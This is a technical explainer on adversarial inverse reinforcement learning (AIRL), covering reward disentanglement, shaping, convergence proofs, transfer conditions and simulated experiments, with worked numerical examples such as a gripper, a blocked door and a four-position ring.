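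A gripper can move left, towards the slot, or right, away from it. Its current state has a reward of 0, the state on the left has a value of 5, the state on the right has a value of 3, and γ is 0.9. V for the current state is then 4.65.

| Action | Value of next state | Q | f = Q − V | Expert's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 4.5 | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Right | 3 | 2.7 | −1.95 | 0.14 |

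As long as the environment stays the same, the advantage is a valid reward. Training a new policy on it, with the same bonus for randomness, reproduces the expert's behaviour. It also makes learning easy, because each action's advantage already includes its long-term consequences.

However, those are the consequences it had in the training environment. If someone reverses the motor's wiring so that the command "left" moves the gripper right, the network f(s,a) still scores "left" at −0.15 and "right" at −1.95, and a policy trained on it will move away from the slot. Such a reward is nearly a copy of the expert's policy in another form, and Fu and colleagues call it "heavily *entangled*" with the dynamics.

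### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get a reward that can survive such a change, Fu and colleagues built f from two networks:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The network g is meant to learn the reward and h to learn the potential in a shaping term. The discriminator has the same form as before, but it uses the new f and also takes the next state s' as an input.

The split works because an advantage already has this structure. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert's reward r depends only on the state, then

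advantage = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

The two expressions agree when g = r and h = V. In the gripper example, g = 0 and h = V give 0.9 × 5 − 4.65 = −0.15 for moving left, as in the table. With the motor reversed, the command "left" leads to the state worth 3, and the same formula gives 0.9 × 3 − 4.65 = −1.95. The score now depends on the state the gripper reaches rather than the command sent to the motor.

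The split helps only if g cannot depend on the action. Fu and colleagues' general formula allows g(s,a), but then g could learn the whole advantage while h stayed at zero, and f would be as entangled as before. They used g(s,a) when they only wanted to imitate the expert, and a state-only g when they wanted to reuse the reward.

Under further conditions on the environment, g should equal the expert's reward plus a constant, and h the expert's value function plus a constant. If the dynamics are random, f only estimates the advantage from a single sample of the next state.

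### The training loop

The algorithm as Fu and colleagues give it has seven lines:

1. Obtain trajectories from the expert.
2. Initialise the policy π and the discriminator, which here means g and h.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 7 for a chosen number of rounds.
4. Run π in the environment and record its trajectories.
5. Train the discriminator, by logistic regression, to classify steps as the expert's or the policy's.
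6. Set the reward for each step to log D − log(1 − D).
7. Improve π on this reward with any policy optimisation method.

In line 5, the program must evaluate π(a|s) for the expert's actions as well as the policy's own. Training then raises f on steps from the expert's data with weight 1 − D and lowers it on steps from the policy's data with weight D. If a step is equally common in both, the two effects balance at D = ½.

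The formula in line 6 is the two generator losses of GAN-GCL again, with the sign reversed to make a reward. Since D and 1 − D have the same denominator, it simplifies to

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s).

(The trajectory version of this reward has the wrong sign in the background section of Fu and colleagues' paper, but the sign is correct in the algorithm and the appendix.) The average of −log π over the policy's own behaviour is the policy's entropy, so line 7 maximises the expected total of f plus that entropy.

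Suppose f is −0.5 for some action, which the current policy chooses with probability 0.2. Then exp(f) is 0.61, D is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.2), or about 0.75, and the reward is −0.5 + 1.61, or about 1.11. The discriminator classifies the step as probably the expert's, and the positive reward tends to make the policy choose the action more often. The next table shows how the reward changes as the action becomes more common and f stays the same.

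| π(a\|s) | D | Reward f − log π |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.43 | −0.28 |

At a probability of 0.61, the policy chooses the action as often as f implies the expert does. Above 0.61, the reward is negative and pushes the probability back down.

imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a page in the documentation of a widely used Python library, gives an idea of the practical scale. Its example task is CartPole, in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, one of the easiest tasks in the field. The program takes 60 expert episodes, matches each batch of 2,048 expert steps with as many from the policy, and updates the discriminator 16 times per round. Matching the expert takes about 2 million steps in the environment. The page also warns that the expert must act with some randomness. This follows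 from f = log π_E: if the expert never takes an action, its log-probability is minus infinity, and no network can output that.

Although line 7 allows any policy optimiser, the choice can affect the learned reward. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two common choices. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience and adds its own entropy bonus, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in the form they analyse, maximises reward alone. They recommend SAC for imitating the expert, with several policy updates for each discriminator update. For recovering a reward they recommend PPO, because they prove that SAC leaves an extra term in the learned reward. That term depends on how random the policy will be in the next state, and therefore on the original dynamics. But the proof assumes that the expert maximises reward alone while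 the learner also maximises entropy. In Gleave and Toyer's analysis both maximise entropy, and the extra term does not arise. The safer conclusion is that the learner's objective should match the expert's.

### Three things called "the AIRL reward"

People use the phrase "the AIRL reward" for three different quantities, and a claim about one of them may be false of the others.

| Quantity | What it is | Value if training succeeds completely | Use |
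|---|---|---|---|
| f − log π | The training signal | 0 for every step | Improving the policy during training |
| f | The discriminator's learned part | The expert's advantage, log π_E | Reproducing the expert in the same environment |
| g | The part of f without shaping | The expert's reward plus a constant, under further conditions | Training a new policy in a changed environment |

Like GAIL's discriminator, the training signal measures how the current policy differs from the expert, so it disappears when the policy matches the expert and is useless once training has ended.

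Both f and g remain informative, but f gives more guidance at each step. In the gripper example, f is already higher for left than for right two moves before the slot, while g may be 0 everywhere except at the slot. A new policy trained on g has to discover the slot by exploring. Keeping the shaping term would speed this up, and in principle it is harmless, because a potential difference computed from the actual next state preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. In practice, however, the values of h come from the old environment, so if someone has since put up a wall, h will still be higher for the states behind it.

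The imitation library's code separates three quantities. One function returns f − log π for the discriminator, `reward_train` is the network used to train the policy, and `reward_test` is the same network without the shaping term, for use after training. A claim that a learned AIRL reward did or did not transfer to a new task is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three was used.

### What the original derivation establishes

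Fu and colleagues justified AIRL as a way of solving the maximum causal entropy problem. Their argument runs parallel to the one for GAN-GCL. The gradient of the discriminator's objective is

E_expert[df/dθ] − E_μ[w · df/dθ], with w = exp(f) / (½exp(f) + ½π),

where μ is now an equal mixture of single steps from the expert and the policy. The weight w is simply 2D, so it is 1.5 in the worked step above and falls to 1 when the policy catches up. Fu and colleagues argue that this expression equals the importance-sampled gradient of maximum causal entropy IRL whenever the policy is optimal for the current f.

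Arenz and Neumann later showed that this argument is incomplete, because the weights are correct only if the policy already matches the expert. *f-IRL* reached the same conclusion by a similar route. The weights can be wrong because the discriminator compares exp(f) with π(a|s), which both describe actions, while a correct importance weight also depends on how often the expert and the policy visit each state.

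Gleave and Toyer prove a more limited version, assuming deterministic dynamics and no discounting. If f is already the advantage for some reward, and π is already the best policy for that reward, then a discriminator update moves in the same direction as a maximum entropy IRL update. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) proves a similar statement for maximum causal entropy IRL, also without discounting and with the same assumptions about f and π. But nothing forces f to be an advantage during training, so Gleave and Toyer say that their theorem does not demonstrate convergence, although it gives some intuition for why AIRL often works well.

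Together these results show that a learner that has reached the right answer will stay there, but they do not explain why a learner that starts with a random policy and a random f should reach it.

### A policy update that is not a GAN update

Arenz and Neumann also object to calling AIRL adversarial. In a GAN, the generator trains against a discriminator that stays fixed until the next round. AIRL's discriminator contains the policy, so it changes while the policy trains. If it stayed fixed, the reward would be f − log π_old, where π_old is the policy that produced the latest trajectories. AIRL instead maximises f − log π, where π is the policy being updated. According to Arenz and Neumann, this objective "does not correspond to the generator objective of any known adversarial formulation", so nobody had shown that the convergence theory of GANs applies to it.

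The difference matters when the policy update is large. In the earlier example, the action has f = −0.5 and an old probability of 0.2. If its only alternative has f = −0.93 and an old probability of 0.8, the fixed reward is 1.11 for the first action and −0.71 for the other, however often the policy chooses them. The policy maximizes this reward by always taking the first action, but the expert takes it only 61% of the time. Under AIRL's objective, the reward for the first action falls as the policy chooses it more often, and the best policy matches the expert exactly, at 61% and 39%. For a very small update, both objectives change the policy in the same direction, which is why GAN theory has to assume small updates.

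Arenz and Neumann then justify AIRL in another way, which they call *non-adversarial imitation learning*. Write d_E(s,a) for how often the expert visits a state and takes an action there, and d_π(s,a) for the same frequency under the policy. The aim is to minimise the KL divergence from d_π to d_E,

D_KL(d_π ‖ d_E) = E_π[log(d_π(s,a) / d_E(s,a))].

This direction of the divergence, the "reverse" KL, heavily penalises the policy for doing things the expert never does, but much less for leaving out some of what the expert does. One could try to minimise it by using log(d_E/d_π) as a reward, but that reward depends on the policy being trained, so it becomes wrong as soon as the policy changes.

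Their solution is to compute the ratio for the old policy and add a penalty for moving away from it. The new policy maximises

E_π[log(d_E(s,a) / d_old(s,a)) + log π_old(a|s) − log π(a|s)].

Arenz and Neumann prove that this quantity is a lower bound on −D_KL(d_π ‖ d_E), and that the two are equal when the new policy is the same as the old one. Any change to the policy that raises the bound therefore raises −D_KL(d_π ‖ d_E) by at least as much, so even a small improvement on this objective brings the policy closer to the expert. Recomputing the bound from each new policy and repeating the process leads to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy brings further improvement. The expectation-maximisation algorithm in statistics uses the same idea.

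AIRL fits this scheme without any change. A well-trained classifier's log D − log(1 − D) approximates the log of the ratio between the two kinds of data, here log(d_E/d_old). In AIRL it also equals f − log π_old. Therefore

f ≈ log(d_E(s,a) / d_old(s,a)) + log π_old(a|s),

which is exactly the first two terms of the new objective. When AIRL maximises f − log π, it is taking one step of the non-adversarial algorithm. The proof assumes a perfect discriminator in every round, which Arenz and Neumann admit is a very strong assumption, though GAN theory makes it too. Unlike GAN theory, the proof doesn't require small policy updates.

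The same formula corrects the earlier account of f. Splitting each frequency into a part for the state and a part for the action gives

f(s,a) ≈ log(d_E(s) / d_old(s)) + log π_E(a|s).

So f is the expert's advantage plus a correction for states that the learner visits too rarely or too often. If the expert visits a state twice as often as the learner, f is higher by log 2, about 0.69, for every action there. The correction disappears only when the learner visits every state as often as the expert does. If the policy network is too simple to match the expert, or training stops early, the correction stays in f and therefore in the learned g and h.

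Researchers disagree about whether AIRL minimises the reverse KL divergence. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, said that it does, but they derived this using an ordinary discriminator. *f-IRL* rejects their description. It derives essentially the same expression for a fully trained f as Arenz and Neumann do, and objects that such an f depends on the current policy and so cannot be a fixed reward function. The description and the objection can both be right. Arenz and Neumann explain how the policy can keep approaching the expert while f changes from round to round, but the objection still applies to anyone who takes f from an unfinished run and treats it as the expert's reward.

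There is little direct evidence that the non-adversarial view makes a practical difference, and Arenz and Neumann themselves say the two kinds of algorithm are so similar that a difference is hard to show. They used their theory to design O-NAIL, a method that learns from recorded demonstrations without acting in the environment. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, O-NAIL worked best with 10,000 policy updates per round, while ValueDice, a comparable adversarial method, worked best with one. This agrees with the prediction that large policy updates are safe. But O-NAIL started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, and with the same settings it failed to learn from a random one.

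The convergence proof holds for any form of f, including the split into the networks g and h. It guarantees only that the policy stops at a stationary point of the imitation problem, and it does not determine how the final f divides between g and h.

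## What the mathematics guarantees about the recovered reward

Fu and colleagues proved that, under strict conditions, the split gives a g that equals the expert's reward plus a constant, and a policy trained on g is optimal even after the dynamics change. The conditions are meant to rule out cases such as a shaped reward that fails in a changed environment. One of the proofs has a gap when the dynamics are random.

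### The blocked door

A robot starts in a room S with two doors, L and R. The action "left" takes it through L to the goal, and "right" takes it through R to the same goal. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We then add a shaping term whose potential is 1 at L and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to L ("left") | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
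| L to goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| S to R ("right") | 0 | 0 |
| R to goal | 1 | 1 |

Both routes from S are worth 0.9 under either reward, so an expert behaves the same way under both rewards, and we can't use demonstrations from this building to determine which one the expert is optimizing.

Then someone blocks door L, so that "left" leaves the robot at S. If the learned reward is a table of scores for states and actions, "left" at S still scores 0.9, and the robot can collect that reward at every step. Pushing at the blocked door forever is now worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, while the route through R is worth 0.9. A policy trained on this reward never reaches the goal, although the true reward for pushing at the blocked door is zero.

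The problem arises because the bonus is attached to the action. If the program recomputed the shaping term from the state the robot actually reached, the term for pushing at the wall would be 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the robot would take the other door.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics if both rewards give the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. The table of shaped scores is disentangled if the set contains only the original building, but not if the set also contains the building with the blocked door. The definition is all or nothing, so a reward that leads to a slightly worse policy in one environment fails it. Fu and colleagues left a graded version to future work.

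They also proved that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics can depend only on the state. Their proof uses a loop of three states. Action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and the only action in A or B returns to S. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour. If the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the action-based reward still favours a, and the agent receives a true reward of −1 each time around the loop.

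A shorter argument covers every reward that depends on the current state and action. Under some dynamics, all actions in a state have the same effect. A true reward that depends only on the state then gives no reason to prefer any of them, so a learned reward that is higher for one action produces the wrong policy. As worded, the theorem also excludes rewards that depend on the next state. This is too strong, because shaping computed from the actual next state is harmless.

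### When one environment is enough

The converse is more useful because it establishes when a state-only reward learned in one environment will work in all others. It requires the environment to meet a condition that Fu and colleagues call *decomposability*. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can reach both in a single step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other. This holds, for instance, if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stand still, since each state can then reach both itself and its neighbours in one step.

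By the theorem, a state-only reward r' found by IRL is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is decomposable, and r' reproduces the expert's optimal policy in that environment.

The proof compares the values of actions under the two rewards. With an entropy bonus, two rewards give the same policy exactly when their Q-values differ by an amount u(s) that depends on the state but not on the action. Substituting this into the equation that defines Q gives

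r'(s) = r(s) + γ E[u(s') | s, a] − u(s),

where E[u(s') | s, a] is the average of u over the next states that action a can lead to. Neither r' nor r depends on the action, so this average must be the same for every action in s. If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to one state, and u must therefore be equal at all the states that s can reach in one step. The links extend this equality to the whole environment. So u is a constant, and r' differs from r only by a constant.

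The links matter, for example, when a robot on a ring of four numbered positions must move one place clockwise or anticlockwise at every step. In one step it can reach only even positions from an odd one and only odd positions from an even one, so no odd position is linked to an even one. Let u be 1 at the even positions and 0 at the odd ones.

| Position | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
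| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The bonus of 0.9 at an odd position comes one step before a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the two cancel. Both rewards are state-only, and demonstrations on this ring fit them equally well. Once the robot has a brake, it should park at position 4 under the true reward, but at position 1 or 3 under the alternative, which gives 0.9 per step forever at those positions and nothing at position 4.

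Tasks whose state includes a clock also violate the condition, because two states with different clock readings have no common predecessor. This usually has little effect. The learned reward may include an arbitrary amount for each time step, but if every episode has the same length, these amounts add up to the same total for every policy.

The proof has a gap when the dynamics are random. Fu and colleagues conclude that u must be equal at all the states that s can reach, but with random transitions only the *averages* of u have to agree between actions. Suppose an environment has three states, and every action leads to each of them with probability one third. All the states are linked, so the environment is decomposable. But the actions make no difference, so the expert chooses among them at random whatever the reward is, and every state-only reward fits the demonstrations. The theorem as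 stated is therefore false for this environment. The proof requires that only a constant u has the same average under every action. In the notation of Ng and Russell's condition, (Pₐ − P_b)u = 0 for every pair of actions a and b must imply that u is constant. This requirement is equivalent to decomposability for deterministic dynamics but stronger for random dynamics.

### What AIRL recovers

The other main theorem is about AIRL's own networks. It assumes deterministic dynamics, decomposability, a state-only true reward, a state-only g and a discriminator trained to its optimum. The discriminator's learned part then equals the expert's advantage:

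g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Collecting the terms for each state gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')].

The left side does not involve s', so V − h must be the same at every state that s can reach, and the links again make it the same everywhere. So h = V + c for some constant c, and substituting this gives g = r + (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.9, if h is 10 too high everywhere, g is 1 too high everywhere.

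A constant added to the reward at every step is harmless if every policy collects it for the same number of steps. But if the agent can end an episode early, an extra 1 per step rewards it for prolonging the task, and the theorem does not rule this out.

econirl's *AIRL*, a documentation page for a Python library that estimates rewards from choices, describes a small test that comes close to these conditions, with 16 states, 4 actions, a state-only reward and 24,000 observations. The learned policy's action probabilities were off by only 0.006 on average, while the learned reward had a normalised error of about 0.10. The page also reports losses of 0.005 or less after changes to the reward, the dynamics or the available actions. But the test ran the original policy unchanged in the altered environment, so these losses do not show whether the learned reward can train a new policy.

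### The assumptions, and what fails without each

- The true reward depends only on the state. Many real rewards also include the effort of an action, such as the torque that a motor applies or the fuel that a car burns. A state-only g has no way to represent this. If the expert avoids a door because it is heavy, AIRL can only explain the choice by making the states behind the door less valuable, and that explanation is wrong once someone oils the hinges.

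- The learned reward depends only on the state. Otherwise g can absorb the whole advantage, which is the kind of reward that sends the robot into the blocked door.

- The expert maximises reward plus entropy, with the weight on entropy that the algorithm assumes. For any other expert, f does not converge to the advantage under the true reward, and AIRL will interpret a habitual mistake as a preference. If the expert cares half as much about entropy as the algorithm assumes, all differences in the learned reward come out twice as large.

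- Training reaches the optimum, where the discriminator outputs ½ for every step. Until then, f also contains the correction for states that the learner visits too often or too rarely, which depends on the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues mention a related practical problem. The reward can "forget" what it taught earlier policies, so the final reward may be hard to use for training a new policy from scratch. To reduce this, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

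- The dynamics are deterministic. With random dynamics, one action can lead to several next states, and h(s') changes with luck while the expert's action probability does not. Unless h happens to be equal at all those states, the discriminator cannot output ½ everywhere, so the theorem's starting point is out of reach.

- The environment is decomposable. Otherwise g may contain a separate error for each group of linked states, as on the ring.

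- The data cover every state and transition. Fu and colleagues do not list this separately, but their equations hold "for all" states. In a room that nobody enters, g can only extrapolate, like GCL's cost network.

The theorems give no bound on the error when these conditions hold only approximately, which is always the case in practice because no discriminator is perfect and every set of demonstrations is finite. They give a good reason to choose a state-only reward, but they do not guarantee that the reward recovered in a particular run is correct.

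### A rank condition in place of decomposability

Two papers from 2024, with two authors in common, propose replacing decomposability with a condition on a single matrix. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang and colleagues, also contains the proof about soft actor-critic (SAC) and its extra entropy term. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, uses random matrix theory.

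Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the expert chooses the actions, with one row and one column for each of N states. The condition is

rank(P − I) = N − 1,

where the rank is the number of independent rows. Every row of P − I adds up to zero, so N − 1 is the highest rank possible.

Both papers start from the equation for r' in the proof above and average it over the expert's actions. The result is (γP − I)u = b, where b is the error in the learned reward, r' − r. They then set b to zero, let γ approach 1, and find that only a constant u solves the equation. But b is the unknown, so setting it to zero assumes that the learned reward is already right. The averaging also drops the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately, which the original proof relied on.

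The rank condition is not sufficient, because it tests only whether the expert always ends up moving within the same set of states, wherever it starts. A standard result about such matrices is that the rank is N − 1 exactly when this holds. The ring of four positions passes the test, with a rank of 3, yet the wrong reward in the table fits its demonstrations perfectly.

The rank condition is not necessary either, as an example from the *Rethinking* paper shows, although Zhang and colleagues use the example to argue the opposite. From a middle state, the agent moves to the left end, stays put or moves to the right end, each with probability one third, and it never leaves either end. All three states are linked through the middle one, but the rank is 1 rather than 2, so *Rethinking* concludes that AIRL cannot recover the reward. Whether it can depends on whether the agent or chance decides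 the move, and the matrix P is the same in both cases. If the agent decides, the even split shows that all three destinations have the same value, so only constant rewards fit, and the true reward must be constant too. If chance decides and the actions have no effect, the split gives no information about the reward.

Since P is usually unknown, the random matrix paper treats it as random. Each row consists of N independent draws from an exponential distribution, divided by their sum. The paper proves that P − I has one singular value of exactly 0 and that all the others approach 1 as N grows, differing from 1 by at most order N^(−1/4). Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and a second value near 0 would mean that the condition only just holds. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the theorem.

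The transition matrices of real environments look very different from such a matrix. With 2,500 states, a random P lets the agent jump from any state to any other in one step, with an average probability of 0.0004 for each. In a 50-by-50 maze, an agent can reach at most five cells in one step (its own and four neighbours), so at least 2,495 of the 2,500 entries in every row are zero. The paper extends its theorem to environments with obstacles, but only to obstacles that change P by a low-rank matrix, such as a few altered rows, and it names this as a limitation. In its maze simulations, the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers got wider.

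The difference is large even without barriers. For an agent that wanders at random through an empty 50-by-50 grid, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is (1 − cos(π/50))/2, or about 0.001. The rank condition still holds because the agent can reach every cell, but by a much smaller margin than the random model predicts. A robot arm is even further from the random model, since its joints turn only slightly in one time step.

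The rank condition does not guarantee a correct reward, so a learned reward may fail to transfer because of AIRL's framework itself. The random matrix paper's analysis therefore does not support its conclusion that the cause must be the reinforcement learning algorithm used during training. The choice of algorithm may still matter, and both papers tested its effect.

### Does soft actor-critic spoil the reward?

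SAC is *off-policy*, because it reuses experience from earlier policies, while PPO is *on-policy* and learns from fresh experience. In the *Rethinking* paper, Zhang and colleagues first compared the two for imitation on four simulated tasks: running, hopping, walking and swimming. AIRL learned faster with SAC than with PPO and came close to the expert's performance. However, the SAC version also made several policy updates for each discriminator update, so the choice of algorithm may not explain all of the difference. The expert was itself a SAC agent.

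The order was reversed for transfer. Both papers test transfer by learning a reward in one environment and then training a new policy on it in another, with either algorithm at either stage. Three of the five transfers are between mazes with different walls. In the other two, a simulated four-legged "ant" either loses the use of some legs or gets legs twice as long.

| Reward learned with | New policy trained with | Result over the five transfers |
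|---|---|---|
| PPO | SAC | Close to SAC trained on the true reward in all five |
| PPO | PPO | Among the best only in the simplest maze transfer |
| SAC | SAC | Poor |
| SAC | PPO | Poor |

The papers recommend the first combination, PPO-AIRL + SAC. They present its scores as learning curves averaged over five random seeds, without a table of numbers. PPO-AIRL + SAC also did better than an earlier off-policy IRL method and than copying the source policy by behavioural cloning. Rewards saved at six points late in training all worked about equally well, as did rewards learned from 10,000 or 1,000,000 steps of demonstrations.

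The first two rows use rewards from the same procedure and differ only in the algorithm that trains the new policy. A poor score after transfer can therefore mean that this algorithm failed to find good behaviour, even if the reward was fine. Any transfer experiment needs a comparison with the same algorithm trained on the true reward, and these papers provide one for SAC.

The papers give different explanations for why SAC learns worse rewards, though they appear to describe the same pattern of results. The *Rethinking* paper attributes it to the entropy bonus. The random matrix paper attributes it to variance, on the grounds that an off-policy method has to weight each update by the ratio π/π_b to correct for the difference between the current policy π and the older policy π_b that collected the data. For example, if the old policy chose between two actions with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8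 and the current one uses 0.8 and 0.2, the ratios are 4 and 0.25. Their average under the old policy is 1, but their variance is 2.25, which makes the updates noisier.

One weakness of the variance explanation is that standard SAC does not use these ratios. It takes a stored transition and samples the next action from the current policy, so it needs no such correction. PPO does use a similar ratio when it makes several updates from one batch. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, because SAC differs from PPO in both its entropy bonus and its use of old data. Testing an off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus would separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, inside AIRL, but its returns varied so much between seeds, even for plain imitation in a maze, that they did not recommend it.

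There is also some doubt about which reward the experiments transferred. In both papers, the printed algorithm transfers AIRL's training signal, log D − log(1 − D), to the new environment, whereas the theorems are about g. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, their success is little evidence that g is right.

### Demonstrations under several dynamics

AIRL recovers a transferable reward from one environment by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Another approach is to drop that assumption and observe the expert in more than one environment. In the building with two open doors, the true reward and the shaped table of scores predict the same behaviour. In the building with the blocked door, the shaped scores predict that the expert will push at the wall, so one demonstration of an expert walking through door R is strong evidence against those scores.

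Three papers from 2026 study this idea or related problems. They analyse IRL in general and use their own estimation methods, so their guarantees do not apply to a reward that AIRL has learned. Fu and colleagues and the two papers from 2024 analyse AIRL itself.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work, including *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. They study which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Instead of classifying a reward as disentangled or not, they measure its loss in each environment, which is the best return any policy could achieve there minus the return of the policy trained on the learned reward, both measured by the expert's true objective. They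 aim to minimize the largest loss over a given set of environments.

The method first cycles through the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then calculates how much small changes in the reward would alter the best policy. If a change doesn't affect the policy, such as an added shaping term or a different score for an unreachable state, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it. The method then requests the expert's next demonstration in whichever environment would add the most information about the still-uncertain parts of the reward.

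Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase the largest loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations cannot remove. This term is zero if the new environment depends only on parts of the reward that the original environments could reveal. The proofs assume a finite number of states, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an expert with a known degree of randomness. If the last assumption is wrong, the error grows in proportion to how far the expert is from optimal.

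The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They measured the largest loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations from a set of ten. In one kind of set, the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while the other kind mixed near-duplicates with very unusual environments.

| Method | Loss × 100, evenly different set | Loss × 100, unevenly different set |
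|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Variety among the environments made the largest difference, and choosing them actively helped mainly when the set was uneven. In the fifth row, the reward learned from a single environment transferred worse than a policy that simply copied the expert. The reward in these tests could depend on the action, so AIRL's theorems do not cover them. Villin and colleagues also did not include AIRL in the comparison.

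In a second test with 100 small mazes, active choice needed only 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Such a maze is informative about the reward even though nobody can complete the task in it, because the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the states it can reach are equally rewarding. In both tests, skipping the first phase worked at least as well as including it, although the proofs require that phase.

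### Estimating the reward with the new task in view

Even if the reward is identifiable in principle, an estimate from limited data has errors that carry over into the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for one source environment with expert demonstrations and one target environment with ordinary data. The usual procedure first estimates the reward, then treats it as known when solving the target task. If the fitted values in the source do not exactly satisfy their own equations, the remaining error directly affects the target reward. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together and prove that this removes the direct effect of that error, although errors in the estimated source dynamics remain.

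One approach resolves the ambiguity over rewards in advance by having the user specify the average reward of some reference behaviour in every state. For instance, the user might specify that giving no treatment is always worth zero. This allows the reward to depend on actions, but the specification is an assumption about the expert that the demonstrations cannot confirm. If leaving a patient untreated is actually worse in some states than in others, the method recovers a reward that differs from the expert's and may fail in the target environment.

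In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, solving the equations together reduced the squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7 when demonstrations were scarce. The resulting policy improved far less, with its loss compared with the best policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method had the same policy loss of 0.168, but its squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the main version. In this test, the final policy's score therefore would not have shown which reward was more accurate.

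*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of states that an expert never visits. It uses observations of many agents with different rewards in one shared environment, such as commuters with different preferences on the same rail network, and assumes that their choices are combinations of a few common patterns. If one agent never visits a state but others do, the method can infer from the others how the first would behave there, provided that the agents who do visit the state cover all the common patterns between them. This does not resolve the shaping ambiguity, because all the agents face the same dynamics, so Tran and colleagues also remove the ambiguity in advance by specifying an average reward.

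With 500 decisions from each of 128 agents, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.88 on a driving task, 0.53 on a navigation task and 0.78 on a simulated recommender system, measured on states each agent had never visited. Estimating each agent's reward separately with a similar method gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. Tran and colleagues tested transfer only in the recommender system, by changing what it offered so that users moved into unfamiliar states. For every additional 10% of time spent in such states, returns fell by about 17 percentage points for two methods that treat each user separately, but showed no clear decline for the pooled method. All three environments were synthetic, and the simulated users' preferences varied along only four dimensions, which suits a method that looks for a few common patterns.

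## Simulated control tasks with a known reward

No real training run meets the conditions of the theorems exactly, so researchers need experiments to find out how well AIRL works in practice. In most of these experiments, they choose a simulated task whose reward is a short piece of code, train an expert on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, and record some of the expert's trajectories. The IRL algorithm receives the trajectories but not the reward. After it has trained a policy, the researchers use the hidden reward to score that policy.

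In a simulated task, unlike an experiment with human experts, researchers know the true reward and can use it to score the learner. They can also score the expert and a policy that acts at random, then compare the learner with both. If the environment changes, they can train a new policy there on the true reward to estimate the score that a perfectly recovered reward would produce.

The main weakness of these tasks is that the experts are programs trained to be close to optimal for the same reward that researchers use to score the learner. They choose each action from the current state alone, and they have the same body and time limit as the learner. Human demonstrators, by contrast, hesitate, change their minds and stop when they think they have finished. The score also measures only behaviour, so testing the learned reward requires holding it fixed and training a new policy on it.

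Fu and colleagues ran both kinds of test when they introduced AIRL. For the continuous control tasks, they trained the experts and the learners with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

### Random environments

The smallest test used randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. Any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1, actions elsewhere earned nothing, and every episode began in state 1. With so few states, Fu and colleagues could store the learned functions as tables and calculate the best policy for a given reward instead of searching for it by trial and error.

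AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward, up to a constant. With a g that could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on both rewards. Training on the state-only reward produced optimal performance, while training on the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

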